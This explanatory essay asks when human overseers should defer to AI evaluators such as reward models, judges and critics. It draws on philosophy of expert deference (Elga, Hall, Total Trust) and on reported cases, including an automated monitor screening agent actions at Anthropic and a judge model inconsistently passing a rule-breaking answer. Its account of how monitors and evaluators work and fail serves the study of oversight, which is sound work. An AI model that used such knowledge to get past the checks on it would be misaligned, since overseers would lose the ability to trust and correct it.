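# When should human overseers defer to AI evaluators that judge better than they do?

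## What is an AI evaluator, and why might an overseer defer to one?

An AI evaluator is an AI system that scores, grades or criticises outputs, often those of another AI system. Developers use evaluators to train models, test them before release and monitor them in use. The overseer is the person responsible for deciding whether an AI system's output or conduct is acceptable. She may be a paid rater who marks answers as true or false, an engineer who approves code before it goes live, or a safety officer who reviews what a software agent did overnight. The evaluator gives her a verdict, which may be a score, a probability or a choice between options.

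Sometimes the evaluator's verdict differs from what the overseer would have concluded herself. If the evaluator has a better record than she does, she has a reason to defer to it. But she often has information that the evaluator was not given, and then it is much less clear that she should defer. Philosophers have long studied the same problem between people. A doctor usually reads symptoms better than her patient does, but the patient may have a symptom that never came up in the consultation.

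### Reward models, judges and critics

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. To build one, a developer shows people pairs of responses to the same prompt, asks which is better, and adjusts the network until the responses that people preferred tend to get the higher numbers. The usual method ties the gap between two scores to a probability. If response A scores a and response B scores b, then

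P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores correspond to a 50% chance that a rater picks A. If A's score is 1 higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it is 2 higher, about 88%. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. These probabilities describe what a rater would pick, which can differ from what is true or safe. Once the network works, the developer can use its scores instead of new human ratings to train a language model towards responses that score well. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described as training with a model of human preferences built from crowdworkers' judgments.

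A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model given instructions for grading something, which might include a marking scheme or a list of rules. It gives its verdict in words. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) used such judges to check whether a chatbot's response broke a given rule. One response encouraged a parent to give a ten-year-old melatonin for sleep and did not suggest seeing a doctor. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that it broke a rule on regulated advice, but passed the same response when the rule was part of a longer rulebook. Reward models and language-model judges are both learned evaluators, meaning their standards come from training on data and not from written rules alone.

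A critic points out flaws, such as a false date in an essay or a missing check in a program, which the overseer can then look at for herself. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on her work at Google DeepMind, Bridgers (2024) described the aim as an assistant model that helps human raters spot flaws in an AI output.

One system can fill several of these roles. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, trained a model to check single sentences for factual accuracy. It splits each sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and then rates the whole sentence. The researchers used it both as a rater on its own and as an assistant to human raters.

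### Why human checking runs out

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot readily check unaided. Ordinary training, as Bridgers put it, assumes that people can more or less evaluate what a model does. Scalable oversight is for when that assumption fails because the model has become more expert than its supervisors. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also refer to handling a large number of items.

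Both problems, volume and difficulty, already exist. On volume, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude, the company's family of models, was producing code faster than people could read it. The fact-checking experiment illustrates difficulty. Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. Their AI rater classified 87.7% of them correctly, while human raters averaged 75.1%. The human raters came from an online recruitment platform that had screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts, and the "correct" answers were labels from more careful human raters. So the AI beat typical raters, but the result does not show that it would beat the best ones.

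Fact-checking is also a task in which the human rater has little personal knowledge to add. She and the AI can both search the web, and neither witnessed the events in the sentence. In a lot of other oversight, the human has more to add. An engineer who approves a change to a program may know who asked for it, what they want it for and what went wrong with the last attempt. She also knows what she is trying to achieve. She could type some of this into a prompt, but some of it is confidential, and some she would never think to mention because it seems too obvious.

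An overseer may have private information, meaning evidence about the question that the evaluator lacks. A model can become much better at judgment, the way someone forms opinions from evidence, without acquiring that information. The overseer can therefore be better informed than the evaluator but worse at judging, so the evaluator's superior record does not settle whether she should defer to it.

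### Credence, calibration and first-order evidence

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone who is sure that a claim is true has a credence of 1 in it, someone who is sure that it is false has a credence of 0, and most people's credences in most claims are somewhere in between. Credences are useful here because an overseer and an evaluator often disagree only in degree. Both may think a piece of code is probably safe, but differ enough that one favours installing it and the other favours another week of tests.

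A forecaster is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies, so that about seventy of every hundred claims it gives a 70% chance are true. Jain and colleagues derived confidence levels for the DeepMind fact-checker by running it 50 times on each sentence. They discarded the runs with badly formed output and took the most common rating among the rest as the verdict. The confidence level was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the verdict. Errors were more common when confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 0.62 or lower, the verdict was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 87.7% overall. The researchers call the scores "fairly well-calibrated".

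A well-calibrated evaluator can still be unhelpful, though. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. A raw reward-model score can't be assessed for calibration in this sense until someone converts it into a probability.

First-order evidence is information that bears directly on the question. If the question is whether a bridge opened in 1932, a newspaper report of the opening ceremony is first-order evidence. The fact that a rater gets 87.7% of such questions right bears instead on how far to trust the rater, and it would be just as true if the bridge had opened in 1950. An overseer who receives a verdict without supporting evidence has to rely mainly on information about the rater's reliability. A good critic can also give her first-order evidence,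 such as the newspaper report.

### Consulting, adopting and handing over

An overseer can use an evaluator's verdict in three ways. She can consult it, which means giving it some weight but still making up her own mind. She can adopt it, so that if the evaluator reports a 10% chance of harm, she also believes the chance is 10%. Or she can hand over the decision, so that the verdict determines what happens whatever she believes. Only adopting the verdict and handing over the decision count as deference.

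In some of the fact-checking study's experiments, people consulted the AI by looking at part of its work, such as its search results, before giving their own rating. The researchers also handed some decisions over to the AI by accepting its ratings above a confidence threshold and sending only the remaining sentences to people. Bridgers wanted the human raters in her team's research to neither ignore the assistant nor give up their own decision-making to it.

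Overseers can defer to AI evaluators on a very large scale. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026, and that an online monitor checked every action before execution, usually within seconds. Of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed for that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000. No staff could have judged each of those decisions themselves. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

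Believing an evaluator is different from letting it decide, and an overseer can do either without the other. She may accept that an accident is unlikely and still refuse to go ahead because the accident would be ruinous. Or she may think that a monitor has wrongly blocked a command but leave the block in place, because letting staff overrule the monitor whenever they felt confident would probably do more damage than the occasional mistaken block. Showing that the evaluator's credences are better than hers is therefore not enough to show that it should make the final decision, and a good case for letting it do so need not show that she ought to believe it every time.

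### Claude rates the work that Claude does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, describes a case in which AI evaluators judged something that people inside the company had seen at first hand. The paper aimed to show the public how far AI systems are building their own successors. One of its measurements, the R&D Automation Index, grades research tasks on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Raj reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and that over 90%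 of the work was at AL3 or above, with none at AL5.

Claude also did much of the grading. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

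There is a decent case for this method, since few employees could survey that much work, let alone apply one standard to all of it. But it relies on the records, and staff could easily know things the records leave out. An engineer might spend a morning at a whiteboard working out an experiment and then type a two-line prompt. The records would show a high-level instruction followed by a finished piece of work, which looks like AL4, although she did the hard part. Or a colleague might throw away four failed attempts before keeping the fifth. The records could also make the AI's role look smaller than it was, if the human supervision they show was often a quick glance.

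Anthropic could not have relied simply on asking its staff. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI systems, reviewed the company's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), employees in informal Slack polls estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. METR itself estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities at about twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The two figures don't strictly conflict, because they measure different things, and neither is the share of work that Claude leads. But they illustrate how people very close to the facts can still misjudge the overall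 picture.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* noted that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, but readers of an outside review still have to trust the reviewers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so its readers have to rely on people who saw far more than they did. Having seen less than the evaluator is a familiar reason to defer, but an employee looking at Claude's rating of her own project is in a stranger position because she may have seen more than Claude did.

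### The patch

In a hypothetical case, a company's coding agent writes a patch, a small change to an existing program, to remove a security check that was slowing the program down. An AI evaluator examines the code, the test results and the agent's description of the change, and reports that the patch is unlikely to do harm once installed. The evaluator has a good record on patches of this kind. The overseer is the engineer whose approval the patch needs. She can follow the code, but she knows from experience that she misses faults that the evaluator catches.

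She also knows that her colleagues decided last week to run the program on a server that outsiders can reach. The material the evaluator received doesn't mention this. With the check gone, the plan might make the patch dangerous, or it might make no difference if other defences on that server already do the same job. She is unsure how much weight to give this fact, and the evaluator, which would probably make better use of it, doesn't have it.

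If she adopts the verdict, she ignores what she learned at the meeting, but if she keeps to her own view, she loses the benefit of an evaluator that reads code better than she does. Often the right response will be to describe the plan to the evaluator and ask again. But she may not be free to disclose the plan, or may have only a half-remembered remark to pass on, and she would be relying on the evaluator to respond sensibly to the new information. Even a second verdict that took everything into account would not settle whether to install the patch, since that depends on how bad the harm would be as well as how likely it is.

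## How does having better evidence differ from judging it better?

The engineer in the patch case knows something that the evaluator does not, and the evaluator reads code better than she does. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2007) separated these two advantages with the example of a local weather forecaster. When she gives rain a 60% probability, he does too. In doing so, he assumes both that she has all his information about the weather and more, and that she forms sensible opinions from it. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. She might have plenty of data but be drunk, or be sober and careful but lack a relevant fact that he knows.

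### Experts and gurus

Elga imagines that he has been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain. The forecaster doesn't know this, and her probability for rain is 5%. Elga thinks, roughly, that his own probability should be what hers would be if she knew about the seeding. This takes into account that the seeding makes rain much more likely, and it still relies on her judgment, because he regards her as the better judge of the weather.

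In Elga's terms, one treats an advisor as an expert when one defers to both her information and her judgment, and as a guru when one defers to her judgment only. To state this exactly, write P for the credences of the person taking advice, P′ for a set of credences that the advisor might have, and H for the claim they are both considering. The vertical bar means "on the supposition that". Treating the advisor as an expert means that

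P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H).

In words, supposing that the advisor's opinions are P′, one's own credence in H equals the credence that P′ gives to H. Treating her as a guru means that

P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X),

where X is all the relevant information that one has and she lacks. Here one's credence in H equals the advisor's conditional opinion, which is what she would believe about H on the supposition that X is true. The forecaster can have a conditional opinion about cloud-seeding without suspecting that anyone is doing it, much as a doctor can know what she would diagnose if a patient had a rash.

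The expert formula is a special case of the guru formula. If the advisor is already certain of X, or thinks X has no bearing on H, then P′(H | X) equals P′(H) and the two formulas agree. They differ only when the person deferring knows something that would change the advisor's probability for H.

Elga applies the same idea to a person's own future opinions. Joe is sure that he had sushi for breakfast, but he expects that in a year he will have forgotten and will doubt it. Bob expects that at midnight he will be drunk and certain that he can drive perfectly. Neither man should adopt his expected future opinion now, but the reasons differ. Joe's future self will have lost information. Joe can still treat that self as a guru, because it would agree that he ate sushi if it had this morning's memories. Bob's future self will reason badly, and more facts won't fix that. Likewise, an overseer can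 fill a gap in an evaluator's evidence by telling it what it has missed, but she can't expect to fix poor judgment that way.

### Databases and analysts

Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, drew a closely related distinction while writing about objective chance. Philosophers often treat chance as an advisor. Someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and nothing else relevant, should be 50% confident that it will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* gives Hall's names for two kinds of advisor that chance might be. A database expert deserves deference because it contains so much information, and an analyst-expert deserves it for being, in Hall's words, "particularly good at evaluating the relevance of one proposition to another". In everyday terms, a complete archive of rainfall records would be a database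 expert, and a good statistician with no records of her own would be an analyst-expert.

Deferring to chance as an analyst means using its conditional probabilities. If someone's evidence is E, and the chance of an outcome given E is x, then her credence in the outcome should be x. This has the same form as the guru formula, with E in place of X. Suppose that at nine o'clock a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads at ten, and at ten she sees it land heads. She shouldn't stay 50% confident in heads, but she can keep deferring to the nine o'clock chances, because the chance of heads given that the coin lands heads is 100%.

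The Encyclopedia traces Hall's interest in conditional chances to a problem for theories on which the chance of heads just summarizes how often the coin lands heads over the whole history of the world. If a coin has a one-half chance of heads and people have tossed it only a few times, it has some minute chance of landing heads a million times in a row. But if it did, nearly all its tosses would be heads, and the chance of heads would never have been a half. So anyone who knows that the chance is a half can rule out the long run of heads, even though the chance function gives that run a positive probability. Merely learning the advisor's opinion can therefore supply information that the advisor has not used.

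An overseer can also have evidence that an AI evaluator lacks. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the researchers could see how much the AI rater's repeated runs agreed, but no single run could take that agreement into account. Elga's formula allows for such evidence because he defines X as the extra information one has, supposing that the advisor's opinions are P′.

But the evaluator already has much of what an overseer knows. In *Local and Global Deference*, Gallow discusses "admissible" evidence, which leaves one with as much reason to defer as before. He proposes that whatever might be the expert's own total evidence is admissible. If the engineer spends an hour reading the same code and test results that the evaluator examined, she may feel that she knows the patch intimately, but she hasn't learned anything the evaluator lacked. By Gallow's principle, she should keep deferring.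 The plan to move the program to an exposed server is different because the evaluator never received it.

### Four combinations

A general notion of authority can hide the difference between evidence and judgment. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) follows the philosopher Christoph Jäger in defining an authority as being in a "substantially advanced epistemic position" relative to the person relying on it. In the patch case, it is more useful to compare the evaluator and the engineer on evidence and judgment separately, because knowing whose overall position is more advanced wouldn't tell the engineer what to do.

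| | The evaluator judges better | The overseer judges better |
|---|---|---|
| **The evaluator has better evidence** | Adopt its verdict | Get its evidence and judge that evidence herself |
| **The overseer has better evidence** | Give it her evidence and ask again | Keep to her own view |

An evaluator that has better evidence than the overseer and also judges it better is an expert in Elga's sense. It might have run thousands of tests whose results she has no time to read, and also be better than she is at interpreting them. If she has nothing to add, she should adopt its verdict.

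The drunk forecaster has better evidence and worse judgment, so the obvious thing to do is look at her charts. An AI system that reads every log from a software agent's overnight work, but raises an alarm whenever it finds the word "delete", is in a similar position. The overseer should open the log to see what the agent deleted. If she can't, the alarm is still some evidence of a problem. Elga holds that one should defer only partially to a drunk forecaster, but he doesn't think one should ignore her. If the forecaster seems frightened, she may have seen a storm on the radar.

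An overseer with both better evidence and better judgment has little reason to change her mind, though even a weak evaluator may point out a flaw that she can check for herself. The patch case belongs in the table's remaining cell, where the evaluator judges better but the overseer has evidence it lacks.

Usually, however, neither the evaluator nor the engineer has all the evidence the other has. The evaluator may have read forty files that the engineer skipped, while she went to a meeting that it has no record of. The guru formula works well here. The evaluator's opinions already reflect the forty files, and supposing X to be true adds what she learned at the meeting, so she doesn't have to read the files. If she were the better judge, she would need to read them, because many different bodies of evidence could lead to the same 5%, and the verdict alone would be a poor substitute. Where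 possible, then, the evidence should go to whoever judges it better.

Some private information is about the evaluator, not the patch. Elga (2006), in the final manuscript of *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines a friend who can't think straight in hot weather. Suppose you would have said in advance that, if the two of you disagreed on a hot day, there was an 80% chance that she would be the one who was wrong. When you do disagree on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that she is wrong, however good her judgment usually is. Similarly, an engineer might know that an evaluator does badly on programs in some old language. Typing this into the prompt probably wouldn't make the evaluator any better at reading the language, but knowing it gives her a reason to rely less on the evaluator's judgment for this patch.

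### The patch in numbers

Suppose that the evaluator, knowing nothing of the server, gives a 5% probability that the patch will do harm. It is easier to see what new evidence does to this figure if we turn it into odds. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19, meaning that for every patch like this that does harm, nineteen do not. The strength of a new piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds:

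P′(H | X) / P′(not H | X) = [P′(H) / P′(not H)] × [P′(X | H) / P′(X | not H)].

Here H is the claim that the patch will do harm, and X is the fact that the program will run on a server that outsiders can reach. The overseer thinks X multiplies the odds of H by 20, from 1:19 to 20:19, which is a probability of 51%. When she tells the evaluator about the server, it multiplies the odds by only 4, to 4:19, or 17%. If the company blocks any patch with more than a 30% chance of harm, it would block this one based on the overseer's estimate but not the evaluator's.

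Counting patches makes it clearer where the overseer and the evaluator disagree. Imagine 1,000 patches that look just like this one to the evaluator before it learns X, 50 of them harmful. Suppose that 40% of the harmful patches run on exposed servers, which is 20 patches, and that 10% of the 950 harmless ones do, which is 95. Learning X places the new patch among these 115, so the probability of harm is 20 out of 115, or 17%. For the probability to be 51% with the same 20 harmful patches, only 2% of the harmless ones, or 19, could run on exposed servers. On these figures, the overseer thinks harmless patches like this one rarely run on exposed servers. The evaluator thinks this is fairly common, perhaps because other defences often do the same job as the missing check.

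If the overseer accepts that the evaluator is better than she is at judging how facts bear on harm, she should accept this about the server too, and use the evaluator's factor of 4. Her answer should then be neither 5% nor 51%. The evaluator gave 5% without knowing about the server, and she does know about it. The 51% combines the evaluator's judgment of the code, the tests and everything else in its input with her own judgment of the server. She found that fact, but finding a fact doesn't make someone good at working out what follows from it, just as a patient who notices a rash may have no idea whether it is measles.

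Another reason to prefer the evaluator's factor is that she doesn't know exactly what went into the 5%. If the code contained a public web address, the evaluator may already have suspected that outsiders could reach the program and included some of that risk in its 5%. Multiplying by 20 would then count part of the risk twice. The evaluator's conditional opinion, if coherent, allows for whatever the evaluator had already assumed.

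She also has to tell the evaluator everything relevant she knows, including what is reassuring. Suppose she knows that a separate login system protects the new server. If she told the evaluator this as well, it would divide the odds of harm by 3, from 4:19 to 4:57, and the probability would fall from 17% to about 7%. If she disclosed the exposed server but left out the login system, the evaluator would answer 17%, and she might think she had deferred to it even though she had withheld the reassuring part of her evidence.

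Her own factor would be better if the evaluator were weak on this particular subject. She might have spent ten years defending servers of this kind, while the evaluator's good record came from patches that never left the company's network. She doesn't need to know the exact factor to decide, because anything above about 8 takes the probability of harm over 30%. But the decision depends on how fully she defers. If she trusted both factors equally and took the geometric mean of 4 and 20, which is about 9, she would arrive at 32% and block the patch.

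### Information that the overseer cannot pass on

All this assumes that the evaluator responds soundly to what she tells it, which is a big assumption for a learned evaluator. It also assumes that she can put X into words, that she is free to disclose it, and that the evaluator judges that kind of fact well.

Some evidence can't be put into a sentence. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, retells an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Afterwards her credences are 70% that it is green, 25% that it is blue and 5% that it is violet. Jeffrey argued that she may be unable to state any proposition that captures precisely what she saw, even though its effect on her credences can be described.

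An engineer might leave a meeting in the same position. A colleague hesitated before answering a question about logins, and she now feels uneasy about the server but can't explain why. She could tell the evaluator that she is 70% sure nobody has tested the logins. But the 70% already includes her judgment of what the hesitation meant, and the evaluator would have no way to correct that judgment. A record of her past unease would help. Suppose she had felt this way about thirty earlier patches, and knew how many of them went wrong and how often she felt the same about patches that turned out fine. The evaluator could then treat her unease as evidence with a known likelihood ratio, as it might treat a gauge reading. Without such a record, she has to decide for herself how much weight to give the feeling.

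Confidential facts are often easier to handle, because the guru formula uses the evaluator's opinion on the supposition that X is true, which the evaluator can give without learning that X is true. Roussos points out that experts commonly report conditional probabilities, and he criticises the standard account of deference for singling out unconditional ones. The engineer could ask for the probability of harm in each of three cases: the program stays on the company network, business partners can reach it, or the public can. She would then use the answer that applies, without revealing the plan to the evaluator.

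This won't always work, because asking the question may give the secret away, and some facts are too specific to hide in a list of innocent alternatives. If the secret is that a certain hospital is about to move its patients' records onto the server, even a hypothetical question about hospitals might reveal too much. She can then only estimate what the evaluator would have said, which is still what treating it as a guru requires. She may do this quite well if she has watched it assess similar patches. If news of an exposed server usually led it to multiply the odds by between 3 and 5, a factor of 4 is a sensible guess. If she has never seen it assess anything similar, her estimate may be little more than her own answer.

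It can also be hard to say which facts fall within an evaluator's competence. In a footnote to his manuscript, Elga credits the philosopher Rich Thomason with observing that any sort of evidence might bear on the weather. Deferring to a forecaster about rain could therefore mean deferring to her evaluation of any evidence at all. Suppose someone's only reason to think the clouds have been seeded is that a neighbour boasted of doing it. The forecaster is good at judging how seeding affects clouds, but she may be no better than anyone else at telling whether the neighbour is lying.

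The sensible thing is to split the question. The engineer can judge how likely it is that her colleagues really made the plan, and leave it to the evaluator to judge what the plan would mean for the patch. Suppose she half remembers the decision and is 70% sure of it. On the figures above, the evaluator's probability of harm is 17.4% if the server is exposed and 3.4% if it isn't. Weighting these by her confidence gives

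0.7 × 17.4% + 0.3 × 3.4% ≈ 13%.

This is an instance of Jeffrey's rule for revising beliefs after an uncertain experience, which Roussos adapts to expert testimony. The rule is appropriate only if the experience leaves the conditional opinions unchanged. That condition would fail here if her reason for doubting the plan were also evidence about the danger. For example, she might doubt the plan because the colleague who described it seemed confused about the whole system. If he also maintains the server's other defences, the 17.4% needs revising as well.

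### Raining eggplants

Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely reasonable, whether to an expert or to a guru. He will share his forecaster's confidence that it will snow tomorrow, but if she is confident that it will rain eggplants, he will conclude that she is crazy. He argues that in realistic cases people reasonably discount opinions that fall outside an appropriate range. He adds that even a perfect advisor doesn't deserve absolute trust, because people should never be certain of their own ability to pick out good advisors. Expecting an advisor to be at least as accurate as oneself also requires less than complete deference. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) links that expectation to a condition called Total Trust.

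Both formulas therefore need a limit in practice. Suppose the engineer told the evaluator that outsiders could reach the server, and it lowered its probability of harm from 5% to 0.1%. She should suspect that it had misread her message or mistaken the server for a test machine. She could ask it to explain, and the explanation might be good. But she shouldn't adopt the 0.1% just because the evaluator has usually been right about patches.

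She has to use her own judgment to decide which answers are crazy, but she wanted to defer because that judgment was weaker than the evaluator's. If she had decided beforehand that any factor below 10 was absurd, she would have rejected the evaluator's 4 and blocked the patch, however good the evaluator was. Her own errors can so easily affect where she sets the range that it can't serve as a check on them. Almost everyone's judgment is good enough to rule out eggplants, but a factor of 4 where she expected 20 is a much harder case. How much disagreement she should tolerate depends on how much better the evaluator's judgment is than hers, and Elga gives no general account of how to rate an advisor.

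## When is it rational to let a better judge decide?

Elga's expert and guru formulas are for someone who has already chosen an advisor, and they don't help her check whether she chose well. One way to check is to ask whether she expects to do better by letting the advisor's opinions settle her decisions. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) builds a theory of deference on this question, to replace the usual theory, which fails for any expert who has doubts about herself.

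### Experts who doubt themselves

The usual theory of deference is a principle called Reflection, which applies Elga's expert formula to all of the expert's opinions at once. Under Reflection, supposing that the expert has certain opinions, one should adopt all of them.

Suppose that Alice uses two forecasters, Bob and Carol, who often disagree. A review of last year's forecasts will soon show which was more accurate, and Alice regards that person as the expert, whoever it is. Bob is 80% sure that the review will favour him. By Reflection, if Alice supposes that the expert's opinions are Bob's, she should adopt all of them, including his 80% credence that he is the expert. But if the expert's opinions are Bob's, then Bob is the expert, so on that supposition her credence that he is the expert must be 100%, which contradicts the 80% that Reflection requires.

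Dorst and colleagues call an expert modest if she is not certain that her own opinions are the ones to defer to. Nobody can satisfy Reflection if they think the expert might be modest. Reflection would therefore rule out deferring to Bob because of his doubt, however good his forecasts were. It would also rule out deferring to an AI evaluator that thought a better evaluator might disagree with it.

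Applying Reflection to one claim at a time hardly helps, because Gallow proved that this version differs from the original only for a very peculiar kind of expert. In the simplest case, three possibilities are arranged in a ring, and the expert always gives 50% to the true one and 50% to the next one around. Someone who thinks all three are equally likely can follow this expert on any single claim, but not on everything at once. This exception disappears if we split each possibility in two according to the toss of an unrelated coin.

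A common repair, New Reflection, is the guru formula with one particular fact as the extra information, namely that these are the expert's opinions:

P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | advisor has P′).

If Bob learned that his opinions were the expert's, he would be certain that he was the expert, so Alice can be certain of it too, which removes the contradiction. But Dorst and colleagues show that New Reflection also permits deference to an advisor who is reliably wrong. In a version of their example, a ball is under one of two cups, and someone thinks each is equally likely. Wherever the ball is, the advisor is 80% confident that it is under the other cup. She is unsure what her own opinions are, but if somebody told her, she would work out where the ball was. Her conditional opinions are therefore perfect, and New Reflection holds. But anyone who let her choose the cup for an even-money £1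 bet would lose every time.

So an evaluator's conditional opinions can deserve deference even when its actual verdicts are useless or harmful. The guru formula still correctly specifies what to believe on a given supposition, but an overseer who plans to act on the evaluator's verdicts needs a further condition.

### Deferring opinions and deferring decisions

Dorst and colleagues propose that deferring to someone means preferring that she make your decisions, whatever those decisions are. They compare this to giving her power of attorney. She chooses based on her own opinions but in pursuit of your aims.

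Formally, a decision is a choice from a list of options, each with a value that depends on what the world is like. The person deciding whether to defer uses her own credences to compare the expected value of the option she would choose now with the expected value of letting the advisor choose. The advisor would choose the option that looks best according to the advisor's own opinions, which she may not yet know. She defers if, for every possible list of options, she expects to do at least as well by letting the advisor choose.

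A modest expert can pass this test. Suppose that Carol is 90% sure that the review will favour her, and that Alice thinks it equally likely to favour either forecaster. The numbers come from a two-state example in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025), in which the advisor assigns the truth a probability of 80% in one state and 90% in the other. Alice is about to bet £1 at even odds on which forecaster the review will favour. If she chooses, she expects to break even. If she lets the expert choose, whoever that turns out to be, she is sure to win £1, because Bob and Carol would each name themselves. She should let the expert make any decision that depends on the review, since in both states the expert's credences are closer to the truth than her own 50%.

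### Total Trust

It would be tedious to check every possible decision, so Dorst and colleagues looked for a condition on the two sets of opinions that comes to the same thing. They call it Total Trust. Write E(X) for one's own estimate of some quantity X, which is the average of its possible values weighted by one's credences, and E′(X) for the advisor's estimate. Then one totally trusts the advisor if, for every quantity X and every number t,

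E(X | E′(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

The condition means that if you learn that the advisor's estimate of X is at least t, your own estimate of X is then at least t too. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least". X might be the number of customers that a fault would affect. It can also be a claim, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false, in which case the estimate is the probability that the claim is true.

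Total Trust avoids the trouble with Bob because it doesn't require Alice's credence to match the expert's exactly. Suppose Alice learns that the expert is at least 80% confident that Bob is the expert. Carol is only 10% confident of that, so Alice can infer that the expert is Bob. Her credence that Bob is the expert rises to 100%, which satisfies Total Trust because it is at least 80%.

Dorst and colleagues proved that a person totally trusts an advisor exactly when she would let the advisor make any decision for her. An example illustrates half of the proof. Suppose a dealer would expect a painting to fetch only £80,000 if she learned that a valuer's estimate for it was £100,000 or more. Then she doesn't totally trust the valuer. Suppose also that she can have either the painting or £90,000 in cash, and that the valuer's estimate is never between £90,000 and £100,000. The valuer would take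 the painting if his estimate was £100,000 or more, and the cash otherwise. When he takes the painting, she expects to get only £80,000. She therefore expects to do better by taking the cash every time, so she shouldn't let him decide. A choice like this exists whenever Total Trust fails, as long as the cash sum is close enough to the threshold (£100,000 here) that none of the advisor's possible estimates falls between them.

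Trusting an advisor about every yes-or-no claim is not enough to make it rational to let the advisor decide. The same paper gives a counterexample with three possibilities, where the advisor's credences depend on which one is true. The table shows a bet that pays 29 if the first possibility is true and loses money otherwise.

| | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 | Possibility 3 | Expected value of the bet |
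|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff** | +29 | −3 | −13 | |
| **One's own credences** | 17% | 56% | 27% | −0.26 |
| **Advisor's, if 1 is true** | 45% | 10% | 45% | +6.9 |
| **Advisor's, if 2 is true** | 15% | 70% | 15% | +0.3 |
| **Advisor's, if 3 is true** | 30% | 10% | 60% | +0.6 |

The advisor would accept the bet whatever happened, and the person deferring expects to lose from it. Yet for any claim about the three possibilities, if she learns that the advisor's probability is at least t, hers will be at least t as well. Deferring becomes a problem only when she has to combine several probabilities with payoffs of different sizes. Most decisions about safety require this, so an overseer could trust an evaluator on whether any given claim is likely and still have reason not to let it weigh the payoffs.

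### Expecting the advisor to be more accurate

Someone who cares only about the truth might instead defer because she expects the advisor's estimates to be more accurate than her own. Whether the two reasons are equivalent depends on how she measures accuracy.

A scoring rule gives each estimate a penalty that depends on the truth. The Brier score is the square of the gap between a probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. If someone is 70% confident of rain and reports 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 100%, it is 0.30. A scoring rule is strictly proper if everybody expects the lowest penalty from reporting what they really think. The Brier score has this property, but the unsquared gap doesn't. With the unsquared gap, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so she would do better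 to exaggerate.

Dorst and colleagues proved that a person totally trusts an advisor about a quantity exactly when she expects the advisor's estimate of it to be at least as accurate as hers under every strictly proper scoring rule. Expecting the advisor to do better under one such rule is not enough. Suppose, adapting one of their examples, that someone is 40% confident of a claim and thinks the advisor is equally likely to report 90% or 40%. If the report is 90%, she thinks the claim has an 80% chance of being true, and if it is 40%, she thinks the claim is certainly false. Under the Brier score, she expects a penalty of 0.24 for her own opinion and only 0.165 for the advisor's. Now suppose she is offered a bet that costs 85p and pays £1 if the claim is true. She would decline it herself, but if she let the advisor decide, it would accept after reporting 90%, and she expects to lose 5p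 on average each time that happens.

For this reason, a better score on one benchmark doesn't justify handing over every decision. Before relying on Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker, for example, an overseer would want to know whether she could trust its estimate of 90% when a decision depended on the difference between 80% and 90%. An overseer can also be wrong to expect an evaluator to be more accurate than she is. If her own credences are badly off, she may satisfy all of these conditions with respect to an evaluator that is no good.

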